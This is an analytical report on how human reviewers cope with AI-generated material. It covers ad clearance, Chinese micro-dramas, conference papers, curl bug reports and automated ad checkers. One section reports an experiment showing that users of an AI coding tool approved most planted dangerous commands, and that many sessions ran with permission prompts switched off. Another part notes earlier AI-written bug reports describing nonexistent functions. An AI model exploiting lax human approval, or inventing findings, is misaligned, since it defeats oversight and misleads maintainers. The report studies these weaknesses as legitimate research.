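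How often people caught wrong values depended heavily on the type of mistake. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. One table contained a correct value, but recognizing it as correct required understanding two ways of measuring emissions, and only 21% of people accepted it.

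Rarity can't explain these results, because more than half the values were wrong. Automation bias may not be the main explanation either. Everyone in the experiment saw an AI suggestion, so we can't know how many people would have misread the same tables on their own. The differences between groups are more informative. People with a favourable attitude to AI, measured a week earlier, let more wrong values through than sceptics. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values.

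The experiment also tested three features of the job. Half the participants had to supply the right value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer values, so they let more mistakes through but also accepted more correct values, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though at 75 pence it was small. It also made no difference whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong. This is surprising, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which people's early experience of a system strongly shaped how they used it later.

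The effect of having to supply a correction is a problem for clearance, because a reviewer who objects normally has to explain the problem and then deal with the agency's reply, while approving takes one click. A manager could reduce this difference in effort by asking for a short reason for approvals too, at least on claims that need evidence. That would slow the queue, and reviewers might end up pasting in the same sentence each time.

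Explanations from the machine do not reliably help reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and others in which they reduced over-reliance because checking the answer was much easier than working it out. A reviewer can easily check a price mismatch when the software displays both prices, but checking a fluent paragraph about why a clinical study supports a skincare claim would require reading the study.

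People rely on a machine less if they have to decide before they see its answer. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that users like this less than an arrangement that demands little effort. Deciding first also loses most of the time the machine was supposed to save. Research that Beck and colleagues cite found that people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide.

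Warning labels can instead make people distrust AI-made material. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke with passages from German theses, in which evaluators preferred identical text when it was labelled as human-written, even if the label was wrong. In signal detection terms, an AI label may lower a reviewer's threshold for refusing material without improving their ability to tell faulty material from sound. If so, reviewers would catch more faults but also wrongly refuse more material.

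### Approving by habit

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests. Its newer figure, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

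This result is much worse than the radiologists' 30% miss rate, and the decline is much sharper than any in the mammogram studies. The testers had less reason to care, because they were working in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the real effect would have to be many times larger than the measured one for this kind of approval to be a reliable safeguard.

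The same users are far more critical of plans than of commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans come up less often, and the user usually has an opinion about them. Reading a plan is similar to reading a script in clearance, when the reviewer can still easily change the outcome. Approving commands one by one is more like checking hundreds of finished versions of an ad that all look the same.

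Some users avoid the interruptions by switching off permission requests, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with them off. Clearance staff cannot do that, but a manager with a long queue could have much the same effect by approving whole categories of material in advance.

### How clearance staff differ

None of these experiments tested people who clear advertisements for a living. Clearance staff are trained, apply a written code that people argue about, and can consult each other, and each of these differences could change the results.

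Training gives only partial protection. The radiologists in the hospital study had five to 30 years' experience and still missed more cancers in the clinic than in the test. The skin lesion study found no sign that expertise changed the effect of prevalence, although its measure of expertise was crude. The evidence that expertise helps is stronger for automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used specialists on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used crowd workers with no stake in the answer. Unlike most experimental volunteers, Clearcast's staff have a reason to check, because they may have to defend an approval to the ASA months later.

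The ARPP's staff also have much more time, averaging at least a quarter of an hour per item, while Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took under three seconds. Slips of the finger are therefore unlikely to explain many missed breaches at the ARPP. Such slips would become more likely if a company gave each reviewer thousands of AI-made items a day.

Faults are not especially rare in ordinary clearance either, since about one in seven of the ARPP's broadcast opinions in 2025 was not favourable. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, volunteers whose answers were final missed 19% of tools when 10% of displays contained one, and 31% when 2% did. Better AI models would make fewer mistakes, which could push reviewers' miss rate towards the higher figure. Fewer breaches would still be missed overall. At those rates, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% would reduce the missed breaches among 100,000 items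 from 1,900 to 620.

The code's openness to interpretation makes a bigger difference than training or time. A biopsy can settle whether a tumour is present, but whether an ad implies that rum makes people popular depends on how someone interprets it. The nearest experimental evidence is the 31% catch rate for mistakes that required people to apply definitions, and those definitions were much clearer than a rule about social success. Clearance staff should catch more, because they know their code far better than the volunteers, who had just read a tutorial, knew the definitions. But watching the same ad again may not help a reviewer who has misunderstood the rule.

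The code also affects what feedback reviewers can get. *When experience does not promote expertise* notes that security screeners can't get immediate feedback in real work, because nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. Clearcast's staff learn about their mistakes mainly from the ASA's rulings, which cover only ads that ran. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people report far too many targets. Rulings that reveal only missed breaches could likewise make clearance staff too ready to refuse ads.

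Consulting colleagues might help with this, since someone else may remember a similar ad that ran without complaint. The experiments provide little evidence either way, because the pairs in them were looking for objects and had no rule to argue about. Discussion is most likely to help when people have formed separate opinions first. At Clearcast's ten o'clock viewing, staff could write down their decision on each film before anyone spoke. That would take a few seconds per ad and produce a record of how often the group talked a lone objector out of an objection that the ASA later upheld.

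## AI-made material in real review queues

In the experiments, researchers chose how many items people saw and how many were faulty. Working reviewers must handle whatever arrives, and AI has greatly increased the volume in some queues. Counts from China's broadcasting regulator, computer science conferences and the software project curl show a steep rise. Clearcast's counts showed no such rise by the end of 2025, although British broadcasters had been offering AI-made commercials for over a year.

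### Television ads for firms new to television

Only about 7,000 of Britain's 3 million advertisers run campaigns on television, according to Clearcast figures cited in *Can GenAI unlock ad revenue for cash strapped broadcasters?* (Pennington, 2025). Broadcasters hope to attract some of the others by making commercials cheaper. ITV began using generative AI for small advertisers in September 2024, and its first such ads took around ten hours and cost about £500 each. Channel 4 followed a year later and says its service cuts the cost of a 30-second ad by about 90%. At both channels, staff operate the tools and discuss the results with the client.

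American firms can do more of the work themselves. In September 2025 Comcast, which owns Sky and NBC, added a free video generator to Universal Ads, its ad-buying platform. According to Universal Ads (2025), a business can turn its website or marketing material into a 15-second commercial within minutes and run it with 16 publishers, including Fox, Paramount and Roku. A competitor, Mntn, reports an average of 12 minutes from idea to finished ad. Marketing Brew's *Ready or not, AI-generated ads have come to CTV* quotes Mntn's chief executive as saying that 97% of the company's customers had never advertised on television.

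Such customers may not have an agency or a lawyer to catch mistakes before they submit an ad. In Digiday's *Gen AI creative emerges as new battleground between TV and platforms*, the analyst Jeremy Goldman explains why small advertisers can adopt AI quickly: "There's no approvals, there's no red tape." The lack of approvals also means that a clearance reader may be the first person to question a claim.

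In Britain that reader still works for Clearcast. ITV and Channel 4 both use a video generator called Streamr. Pennington reports that they chose it partly because its makers had given it the BCAP rules, in the hope that Clearcast would approve its ads at the first attempt. No published figures show whether Clearcast does.

In the United States, each publisher decides whether to require clearance. Benjamin notes in *Comcast's Universal Ads looks to attract SMBs by simplifying TV* that Universal Ads runs on Comcast's FreeWheel technology. Publishers on FreeWheel can choose whether an ad has to wait for approval, but Comcast's announcement of the generator does not mention clearance, so it is unclear how many require it.

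Clearcast's script count stayed at about 26,000 in both 2024 and 2025, which gives no sign of a surge. The AI services were also far too small to explain the doubling in the number of films. Channel 4 had two or three clients in 2025 and hoped to build up to 15 a month from January 2026. At one script each, 15 clients a month would add 180 scripts a year, or 0.7% of Clearcast's total. ITV's production team of five made about 1,000 ads for 200 newcomers in 2024, equal to about 3% of the ads Clearcast approves in a year, but mostly before or without the new tools.

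The potential increase is much larger. If 1% of the British advertisers who don't use television each submitted one script a year, Clearcast would receive about 30,000 more scripts, more than doubling its load. Unless it hired more staff, its queue would become very slow well before that. Brian Wieser, an analyst quoted by Marketing Brew, doubts that the American tools will bring in so much new business and expects much of the money to come from local television stations. A shift of ads between channels would change who reviews them more than how many there are.

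Versions of existing ads may become a bigger problem than new advertisers. Barry John, Channel 4's head of sales operations, told Pennington that AI could give one commercial a different final frame for each type of viewer or location, and he expected this use to grow quickly. An advertiser that made 500 endings for one script would add only one to Clearcast's script count but give its staff 500 films to check.

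### Short online dramas in China

The number of China's micro-dramas, serial stories with episodes of under 20 minutes, has already risen in a way that British television output has not. Officials counted 430,000 new series online in the first eight months of 2026, 13 times the total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua reporter Bai's *广电总局：前8个月上线微短剧中AI剧超九成* (2026). By the end of October there were nearly 550,000, and more than 94% were AI-made, according to *2026年AI短剧* (2026), from the technology site TMTPost.

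| Period | New series | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 33,000 | 2,800 |
| January–August 2026 | 430,000 | 54,000 |
| September–October 2026 | about 120,000 | 60,000 |

The 2025 figure comes from dividing the 2026 totals by the officials' multiples. At most 33,000 of the 2026 series were made without AI, about as many as the whole industry released in 2025, so AI accounts for nearly all the growth.

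The National Radio and Television Administration, which regulates these dramas, bases their level of review on budget and subject. Xinhuanet's *广电总局发布AI微短剧分类分层标准* (2026) sets out the limits that apply to AI-made series from 1 July 2026. The strictest level covers series with budgets of 800,000 yuan or more, and series of any budget on sensitive subjects such as politics, religion, the military and the police. The middle level starts at 300,000 yuan, and the lowest covers everything else.

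These levels appear to match the three classes in the regulator's draft measures of June 2026, which National Business Daily printed in *微短剧播出单位不得使用诱导用户沉迷、过度消费等的算法模型* (2026). Before making a class-one series, a company must file a plot summary with the authorities, much as a British agency sends Clearcast a script. A September notice requires user-uploaded series in the top two classes to have a licence or official approval. The platform reviews class-three series itself and reports each title to the regulator, according to The Beijing News's *广电总局：对用户上传微短剧 平台凡播必审* (2026).

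Sorting series by budget made sense when expensive ones were likely to reach more people, but AI has weakened that connection. According to a producer quoted in the TMTPost article, a minute of AI-made drama can cost as little as 500 yuan. At that price, a company could make almost ten hours of drama and stay in the lowest class if it avoided the sensitive subjects. The rules therefore leave the platforms to review most of the new material.

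In September the regulator told the platforms to review every user-uploaded series, but encouraged them to try reviewing series while they were running. On 1 December it ordered "full human review", including a clean-up of series already online. The People's Daily, in *广电总局部署微短剧专项治理* (2026), lists this among eight measures. Others require individuals to upload through a dedicated entrance and bar recommendation algorithms from favouring formulaic stories about domineering bosses, rebirth or revenge.

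Officials publish much more about removals than about reviews. On 6 November, Xinhua's *广电总局部署开展新一轮微短剧专项治理工作* (2026) reported that platforms had removed 75,000 offending series so far that year. That is equivalent to about 14% of the year's nearly 550,000 new series, though some of the removed series were probably older.

Less than four weeks later, the regulator reported 195,000 removals of vulgar or harmful series, 280,000 of copycat series, and 42,000 of material with stolen faces or voices. These figures count individual removals, so a series that three platforms removed may count three times. Dividing their sum by 550,000 would give an implausibly high failure rate.

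Individual platforms' figures also rose. Kuaishou, a video platform, blocked, corrected or removed just over 100 series in one announcement in June 2025. In one week of April 2026, the drama platform Hongguo blocked, penalised or removed 3,522 series, and by 27 October it had dealt with 20,426 low-quality or copycat series. The platforms' standards and sizes differ, and more removals could mean worse series, better detection or stricter rules. None of the totals measures how many acceptable series reviewers refused.

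Human review on this scale is expensive but possible. Suppose an average series lasts 100 minutes. Watching 60,000 new ones a month would take 100,000 hours, or about 800 people each watching six hours a day. The same 800 people would need another nine months to watch the 550,000 series already released in 2026. The real figure could be several times higher, since one popular AI-made series has more than 1,100 episodes and several platforms may each review the same title. The minds of people who watch formulaic dramas for six hours a day are also likely to wander, which is what made volunteers miss rare targets. The order is too recent for anyone to know how it has affected the queue or the dramas.

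### Papers at computer science conferences

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. STOC lists 1,665 for 2027.

The organisers had tried to prevent this. Each author could appear on at most five papers, under their own name, and had to agree to make each paper public. Authors also had to disclose any substantial use of AI and record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. With the rules in force, it received more than 1,600.

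The committee was worried about the quality of papers and talks as well as the number of papers. It wrote that AI now helps people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. The resulting paper can be correct and still lead to a poor talk, because the speaker can't answer basic questions. The committee also expected more mediocre papers from newcomers who don't know the conference's standards.

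If every paper gets three reviews, 1,665 papers require about 5,000 reviews, or 50 for each of the 99 committee members. With 800 papers, a committee of the same size would have 24 each. Outside reviewers will do some of this work, but they come from the same field and may be reviewing for other conferences too.

STOC's submissions rose by 108%, while the committee reports rises of 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences. STOC's deadline came later, after months in which AI had solved several famous problems, and the total might have been higher still without the rules, so the faster growth doesn't show that the rules failed or attracted more papers. STOC's public list skips some submission numbers, including three of the first 28. The reasons are not public, but some authors may have withdrawn papers or never finished submitting them.

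Machine learning conferences have grown even more. Submissions to ICLR, one of the largest, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. The last increase came despite two new limits, which ICLR explains on its blog. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and each person may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference.

The theory conferences have not agreed on a solution. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, proposes sorting papers into separate tracks. Until January, the organisers of FOCS, STOC's main counterpart, are collecting opinions on changes to their review process through a survey by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio.

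### Bug reports to curl

The number and quality of AI-written submissions have changed at curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw. Stenberg (2025), who leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that in September 2025 seven experienced maintainers were handling three or four reports a week and quickly dismissing most of them.

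Many reports at that time contained things an AI had invented. One report in Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. By then, fewer than one report in 20 was real, according to a summary of Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*.

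The reports later returned in much larger numbers, but now they were mostly right. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg calls them "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". In his weekly letter of 24 October 2026, he counted about ten new reports a day and 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. That week was unusually busy, but ten a day is about 20 times the rate of a year earlier.

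Better reports made the maintainers' job harder. They can dismiss a report about an invented function as soon as they see that the function isn't in the code, but a plausible report takes hours or days to investigate. According to Stenberg's slides, AI is good at finding bugs but weaker at judging whether a bug threatens security. Different people also run the same tools and report the same flaw. At ten reports a day, each of the seven maintainers would have ten a week. Even if each report took one person only half a day, that would fill a working week.

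Then, on 5 November, curl received one automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). It came from a scanning service run by Anthropic, and a curl maintainer had asked for the scan. At the September 2025 rate, 45 reports would have taken about three months to arrive. Stenberg reasoned that other people would probably have found and reported the flaws anyway.

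Clearance could face a similar problem. A generator that has learned the BCAP rules may produce fewer ads with obvious faults, which take only a minute to send back, but Clearcast would still have to check the evidence for each claim. A larger share of its queue would then be ads that require slower work, such as reading a clinical study.

### How the responses compare

| Response | Where | What happened |
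|---|---|---|
| Limit per person | STOC, ICLR, curl | Submissions doubled at STOC and tripled at ICLR; no figures from curl |
| Removing rewards | curl | Reports later increased and became more accurate |
| Fee or deposit | Clearcast, for cosmetic versions | No figures |
| Proof of understanding | STOC | Decisions due in February 2027 |
| Disclosure of AI use | curl, STOC | Honest answers soon stopped at curl; no figures from STOC |
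| Lighter checks | curl, China | No figures from curl; China later ordered full human review |
| Closing a channel | curl | Reports came back |

Per-person limits work best when a few people send most of the material. That wasn't the case at ICLR, where fewer than 0.2% of authors were on more than 20 papers in 2026. The one-paper limit affects more people. About 20% of the 20,000 submissions that year had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those had authors who submitted several such papers. Even if the limit had removed all of those authors' papers, it would have cut the total by only 1,600, or 8%. The limit can do little when the number of submitters grows.

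The one-paper limit mostly affects weaker work. ICLR's organisers rejected a quarter of the papers in this group without full review in 2026, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. But they describe many of the papers as excellent, so a stricter limit would exclude good work. A team can get round the limit by adding a co-author who is a qualified reviewer but contributed nothing, and ICLR has asked people to report such offers.

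Limits are weaker still where people can change their identity. LWN reports that when curl banned people for sending AI-written reports, they could open a new account the next day. In October curl began limiting each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, whether or not they used AI. To send a third, a contributor has to get one of the first two finished, which gives them a reason to make it good.

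Curl's decision to stop paying for bugs is harder to judge. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice, which said that rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. Invented reports became rare afterwards, but AI models were also improving, and either change could be responsible. The later surge in reports shows that people had other reasons to send them, such as reputation or a wish to make curl safer. China's ban on promoting formulaic dramas also removes a reward, and may have a stronger effect because most producers depend on views for their income. TMTPost reports that about 95% of producers lose money, so many may leave the business even without further rules.

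None of these queues has tested a deposit that submitters lose if reviewers reject their work. In theory it would discourage careless submissions without costing good ones much. Someone who thinks only about money will submit if

pB − c − (1 − p)D > 0

where p is the chance of success, B the benefit, c the cost of preparing the item and D the deposit. AI can bring c close to zero, so without a deposit even hopeless items are worth sending. If success is worth £100, a submitter with a 2% chance expects to gain £2. A £5 deposit turns that into an expected loss of £2.90, while someone with a 50% chance still expects to gain £47.50. A deposit would not have helped curl much in October, since most of its reports described real bugs, and it would give a reviewing body a financial reason to refuse. Clearcast's possible £250 charge for cosmetic duplicates is simpler because it doesn't depend on the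 decision.

STOC's recorded talk takes an author's time instead of money. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear in the recording, and the committee treats a paper without one as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Having one committee member watch 25 minutes for each of the 1,665 papers would take almost 700 hours, or seven hours per member. An author can still read out an explanation that an AI wrote. A few live questions would be a better test, but somebody would have to schedule and ask them for every paper.

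Whether submitters disclose AI use depends on what they expect to happen if they do. Curl added a question about AI use to its report form, and LWN says this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. They may have expected the maintainers to take an AI-written report less seriously. STOC allows AI, so its submitters have less reason to hide it. AISTATS, another machine learning conference, requires a statement in every paper, even if the authors used no AI. IT Home's *国家广播电视总局：使用 AI 技术生成、制作的微短剧应在明显位置添加提示标识* (2026) reports that China's draft measures require a prominent label for viewers. Disclosure could help reviewers know which mistakes to look for, but it doesn't reduce the number of items they have to read.

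Lighter checks save work if somebody can sort the items correctly. Since 26 October, curl has handled flaws of low or medium severity in public and kept only serious ones private. Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings low and one medium, so all of them could be handled in public if the maintainers agreed with those ratings. Public handling may spare the maintainers some confidential coordination and make duplicates easier to spot, but it also lets attackers read about a flaw before users have installed the fix. curl now lets reporters file lower-severity flaws directly on its public site. A system that relied on reporters' ratings would have worked badly when curl paid rewards, because reporters tended to call everything critical.

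Closing a reporting channel gave curl no lasting relief. The project left HackerOne, the website where it received reports, on 1 February 2026, according to Stenberg's slides, but has since gone back. Stenberg argues that curl could never simply ignore the reports, because some of them describe flaws that put users at risk. A broadcaster can turn away an advertiser it has no time to review and lose only the income, but the flaws in curl remain whether or not anyone reads the reports.

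## Automated first readers in clearance and ad monitoring

An automated first reader is software that checks items before any person does, and either decides on them itself or flags those that may need human attention. The ASA, the ARPP, Clearcast and Google all use one. Of the four, only Google lets the software block an ad that no person has reviewed.

### Who decides what

The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system checks ads that are already public. An ASA briefing note describes three parts. The first collects ads from social media, search engines and other websites. The second filters them with machine learning and, increasingly, with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the third, ASA experts receive a weekly list of the ads the software has flagged, with an explanation of each possible problem, and decide which to pursue.

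Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads* reports that the regulator's AI system led to 41 published rulings in 2024, almost 15% of the total. The ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* reports that it led to 68 of 298 rulings in 2025, or 23%.

Those rulings can't show how many breaches the software found. A formal investigation cost the ASA an average of £1,227 in 2025, and it had set itself a target of 55 to 65 rulings from this source. The number of ads that advertisers changed or withdrew because of the ASA's work fell by a third that year, to 22,383, although the system processed 59.6 million ads, twice as many as in 2024. (One of the ASA's tables dates the earlier total of 28 million to 2023, apparently by mistake.)

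British alcohol and gambling ads must not give a significant role to anyone who is, or seems to be, under 25. The ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026) used software only to narrow the search for ads that break this rule. The system collected about 13,000 ads and found faces in 4,841 of them. An age-estimation model then picked out people who might be under 30. Experts judged whether those people seemed to be under 25, using clues such as clothing or a tagged university account. They found clear breaches in 1.7% of the ads with faces and possible breaches in another 7.8%.

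The five-year margin gives people more ads to check, but it means that an expert still reviews an ad if the software estimates a 22-year-old's age as 28, though not if it estimates 31. The 90.6% of ads that passed seem to include those that the software never sent to anyone, and the ASA does not report checking any of those.

The ARPP and Clearcast use AI to help staff review ads before broadcast, but staff still make every decision. The ARPP has set up Google's Gemini models with its own doctrine and rules to help analyse television and on-demand ads. It is also modernising Invenio, its software for detecting breaches in online ads. Clearcast's *We've partnered with Northell to bring explainable AI to UK ad clearance* (2025) describes a platform that draws on the company's past decisions. When the software highlights a possible problem, staff can see similar earlier cases, the relevant rules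 and a confidence level.

This should make Clearcast's decisions more consistent, but it could also preserve old mistakes. For example, if Clearcast was wrong to reject SodaStream's ad, software that presents the rejection as a precedent would encourage staff to reject similar ads.

In September 2026 Clearcast began selling checks of online and other non-broadcast ads, which don't need clearance. Advertisers upload a script, picture or video to iClear, an AI tool that Clearcast developed with Northell, and it flags possible breaches and suggests fixes. At launch it covered food and drink, alcohol, gambling, harm and offence, and misleading advertising. In the other service, allClear, Clearcast's staff review the ads.

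iClear, the software check, answers within minutes. According to Clearcast's *Compliance checks for non-broadcast ads*, allClear, the staff review, takes up to three working days and costs £350 plus VAT, and Clearcast will help defend an ad in an investigation if its staff have cleared it. It makes no such offer for an ad that only the software has passed.

Neither Clearcast nor the ARPP has published an accuracy figure for its AI.

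### Google's 99%

Google gives its software the most power. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Review Process Uses AI & Human Evaluation For Policy Violations* quotes a policy statement in which Google says its models either block an ad or, in less clear cases, send it to trained staff. The staff's decisions then become training data for the models. Advertisers get many decisions immediately. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most responsive search ads on submission. These ads automatically combine an advertiser's headlines and descriptions.

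Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* states that in 2025 the company's systems "caught over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ever served". According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, that percentage is based on the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked or removed. It therefore measures how early Google caught those ads, not what share of all bad ads it caught. Up to 1% of the 8.3 billion, or as many as 83 million ads, may have run before Google caught them.

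Ads that Google never caught are missing from the calculation. If there were m billion of those, the share of all violating ads that Google stopped in time would be about

0.99 × 8.3 / (8.3 + m).

With one billion missed ads, this comes to 88%, and with four billion, 67%. Google has published no estimate of m. The formula also assumes that all 8.3 billion ads broke Google's policies, and some presumably didn't. Google says it reduced incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80% but doesn't say how many there had been. Google did the counting itself and mentions no outside check.

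Google's training method could also hide some of its models' mistakes. Staff mostly judge the ads that the models send them, so a type of bad ad that the models don't recognise will seldom appear in the training data. User reports can fill part of this gap, and Google acted on more than four times as many in 2025 as in 2024. But users, like people who complain to the ASA, may not notice a false claim.

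### Measured accuracy

The ASA has published the most useful test of a working system. For its *Pulse Report* (2025), the ASA collected nearly 6,000 alcohol-related online ads and gave a language model the alcohol section of the code, examples from past rulings, and principles its experts use. Experts then reviewed every ad the model flagged and a sample of the rest.

They estimated that about 40% of the ads the model flagged had a possible breach (its precision). The model flagged about 65% of all ads with possible breaches (its recall).

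The ASA does not give the number of flags, but its other figures allow a rough reconstruction. It judged 2% of the alcohol ads very likely to break the code and another 2% borderline. If 4% of 6,000 ads had possible problems, that makes 240. The model would have flagged 156 of them and missed 84, and the experts would have had to read another 234 ads that turned out to be harmless. Reading 390 ads is still far less work than reading 6,000. (This leaves aside alcohol-free drinks, which the ASA assessed separately. Nearly half of those ads had possible problems, mostly because they did not state the alcohol content clearly.)

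The recall figure is uncertain because it depends on a sample of unflagged ads that the experts read, and the ASA does not report the sample's size. If they read 200, they would expect to find about three with problems. By chance they could find one, which would put recall at 85%, or six, which would put it at 48%.

The model did best on clear-cut rules. The borderline ads mostly hinted that alcohol leads to happiness, confidence or sexual success, the kind of message that outside raters often saw in cleared television ads. People disagree about those ads too, so some of the model's errors on them come from vague rules.

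Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, compared language models directly with the ASA's decisions. They took 126 rulings under the British code for non-broadcast ads and had an image generator make ten pictures of each breach. They also edited pictures to remove the breach while leaving everything else alone. Each model then had to identify which rules, if any, a picture broke. The results include F1, a combined score that is high only if both precision (P) and recall (R) are high:

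F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Readers can calculate precision from the other two figures. The last two rows are for the same small model, Gemma 4, first with ordinary instructions and then with a method that Kim and colleagues developed.

| Model | Recall | F1 | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 61% | 54% |
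| GPT-5.4 mini | 37% | 45% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 with the new method | 70% | 75% | 81% |

Recall varied widely, but with ordinary instructions only 50% to 57% of the breaches these models reported matched the ruling. The better models found more of the real breaches, but their objections were no more likely to be correct. In a real queue, where most ads comply, precision would probably be even lower.

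The new method turns each rule into a set of yes-or-no questions about the picture, joined by "and", "or" and "not", which can be changed when the rule changes. Until October 2022, for instance, a gambling ad broke the rule on youth appeal only if it appealed more to children than to adults. Since then, strong appeal to under-18s has been enough, unless the advertiser has taken steps to limit it. When the researchers updated the questions to match, the software's answer on a casino ad with a cartoon mascot changed from compliant to non-compliant, as the ASA's had. However, the method can't reason from earlier cases, which is a large part of what clearance staff do.

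The test was easier than clearance because the pictures came from descriptions of known breaches, and the researchers discarded any in which the breach was unclear. None of the models had to decide whether a clinical study supported a claim. The models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better.

Dutch researchers tested a narrower task in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025). They removed labels such as "#ad" from 1,143 Instagram posts and asked small, cheap models whether each post was an ad. The best model scored an F1 of 93%, against 88% for a simple statistical method based on word counts. Scores fell by more than ten points on ambiguous posts. The models' reasons were weaker than their answers and often cited no rule or cited one unclearly, which would be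 a problem for a regulator that had to defend a decision.

Giving the models the full Dutch code did not consistently help them spot ads. One model, GPT-5 nano, missed more ads with the code and its explanatory notes than with just the code's name. In *AusClinBench* (2026), by contrast, only 12 of 28 models correctly answered from memory whether a medical practice could quote patients' reviews on its website, but all 28 did when they saw the relevant clause, which contained the answer, including the size of the fine. A rule's text helps a model that doesn't know the rule, but it helps much less when the model has to decide whether an unclear case falls under it.

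Tests on other kinds of content rules have had mixed results. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 57.7 on a test using the rules of large online communities, in which a system that never flags anything scores 50. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested models on videos that advertisers might not want to appear beside. Human reviewers had higher F1 scores than the models in every category, although the best models found about as many of the problem videos. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system whose F1 score came within about 0.5% of human reviewers' on cases that policy experts had labelled. For each policy, its operators check the model and its instructions against such cases before using them, which may explain why it did so much better.

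### A million items

Even very accurate software leaves people with a lot to read. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives a million AI-made ads in a year and 1% of them break the code. Its software catches 95% of the breaches, a generous figure compared with the 65% that the ASA measured, and wrongly flags 5% of the other ads.

| | Break the code | Comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so a person reads them | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
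| Not flagged, so nobody does | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 16% of the ads that people read are real breaches. At the ARPP's average of 2,200 items per person a year, the job takes about 27 people, the same number as the ARPP's entire permanent staff. Without the software, it would take about 455.

Most of the reviewers' work comes from wrong flags. If the ads improved until only 0.1% broke the code, people would still have to read 50,900 of them, and fewer than 2% of those would be real breaches. The platform would need 23 reviewers instead of 27. Halving the rate of wrong flags, with the ads unchanged, would cut the number from 27 to about 16.

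Reviewers will also make mistakes with the ads they read, especially if they trust the software too much. If they wrongly approve 10% of the 9,500 breaches, another 950 will get through, nearly twice as many as the software missed. But those 950 are all among the 59,000 ads that people have read, so the platform can look for them by giving some of those ads to a second reader or asking the first reader to explain a decision.

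The 500 bad ads that the software missed are more dangerous because nothing distinguishes them from the 940,500 good ads around them. They are also unlikely to be random, because software tends to repeat its mistakes on similar ads. A dishonest advertiser who gets one bad ad through can therefore run hundreds of variants. The 500 may also include some of the worst cases, since *GMP* (2026), a test of more than 20 models on content rules, found that even the strongest had trouble with rare, high-risk material.

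### Shared blind spots

The example assumes that the software finds 95% of breaches whatever produced the ads. That is doubtful when the generator and the checker are similar models. Some generators already have the advertising code built in, as Streamr does at ITV and Channel 4. If a generator avoids every breach it can recognise, any breaches left in its ads are ones it can't recognise, and a checker with similar training may miss them too.

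Research on language models gives some reason to expect this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. This happened substantially more often among more accurate models and among those from the same developer or with the same underlying design. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that a more accurate set of AI judges does not necessarily make more independent mistakes, so a vote of eight to two may be weaker evidence than it seems.

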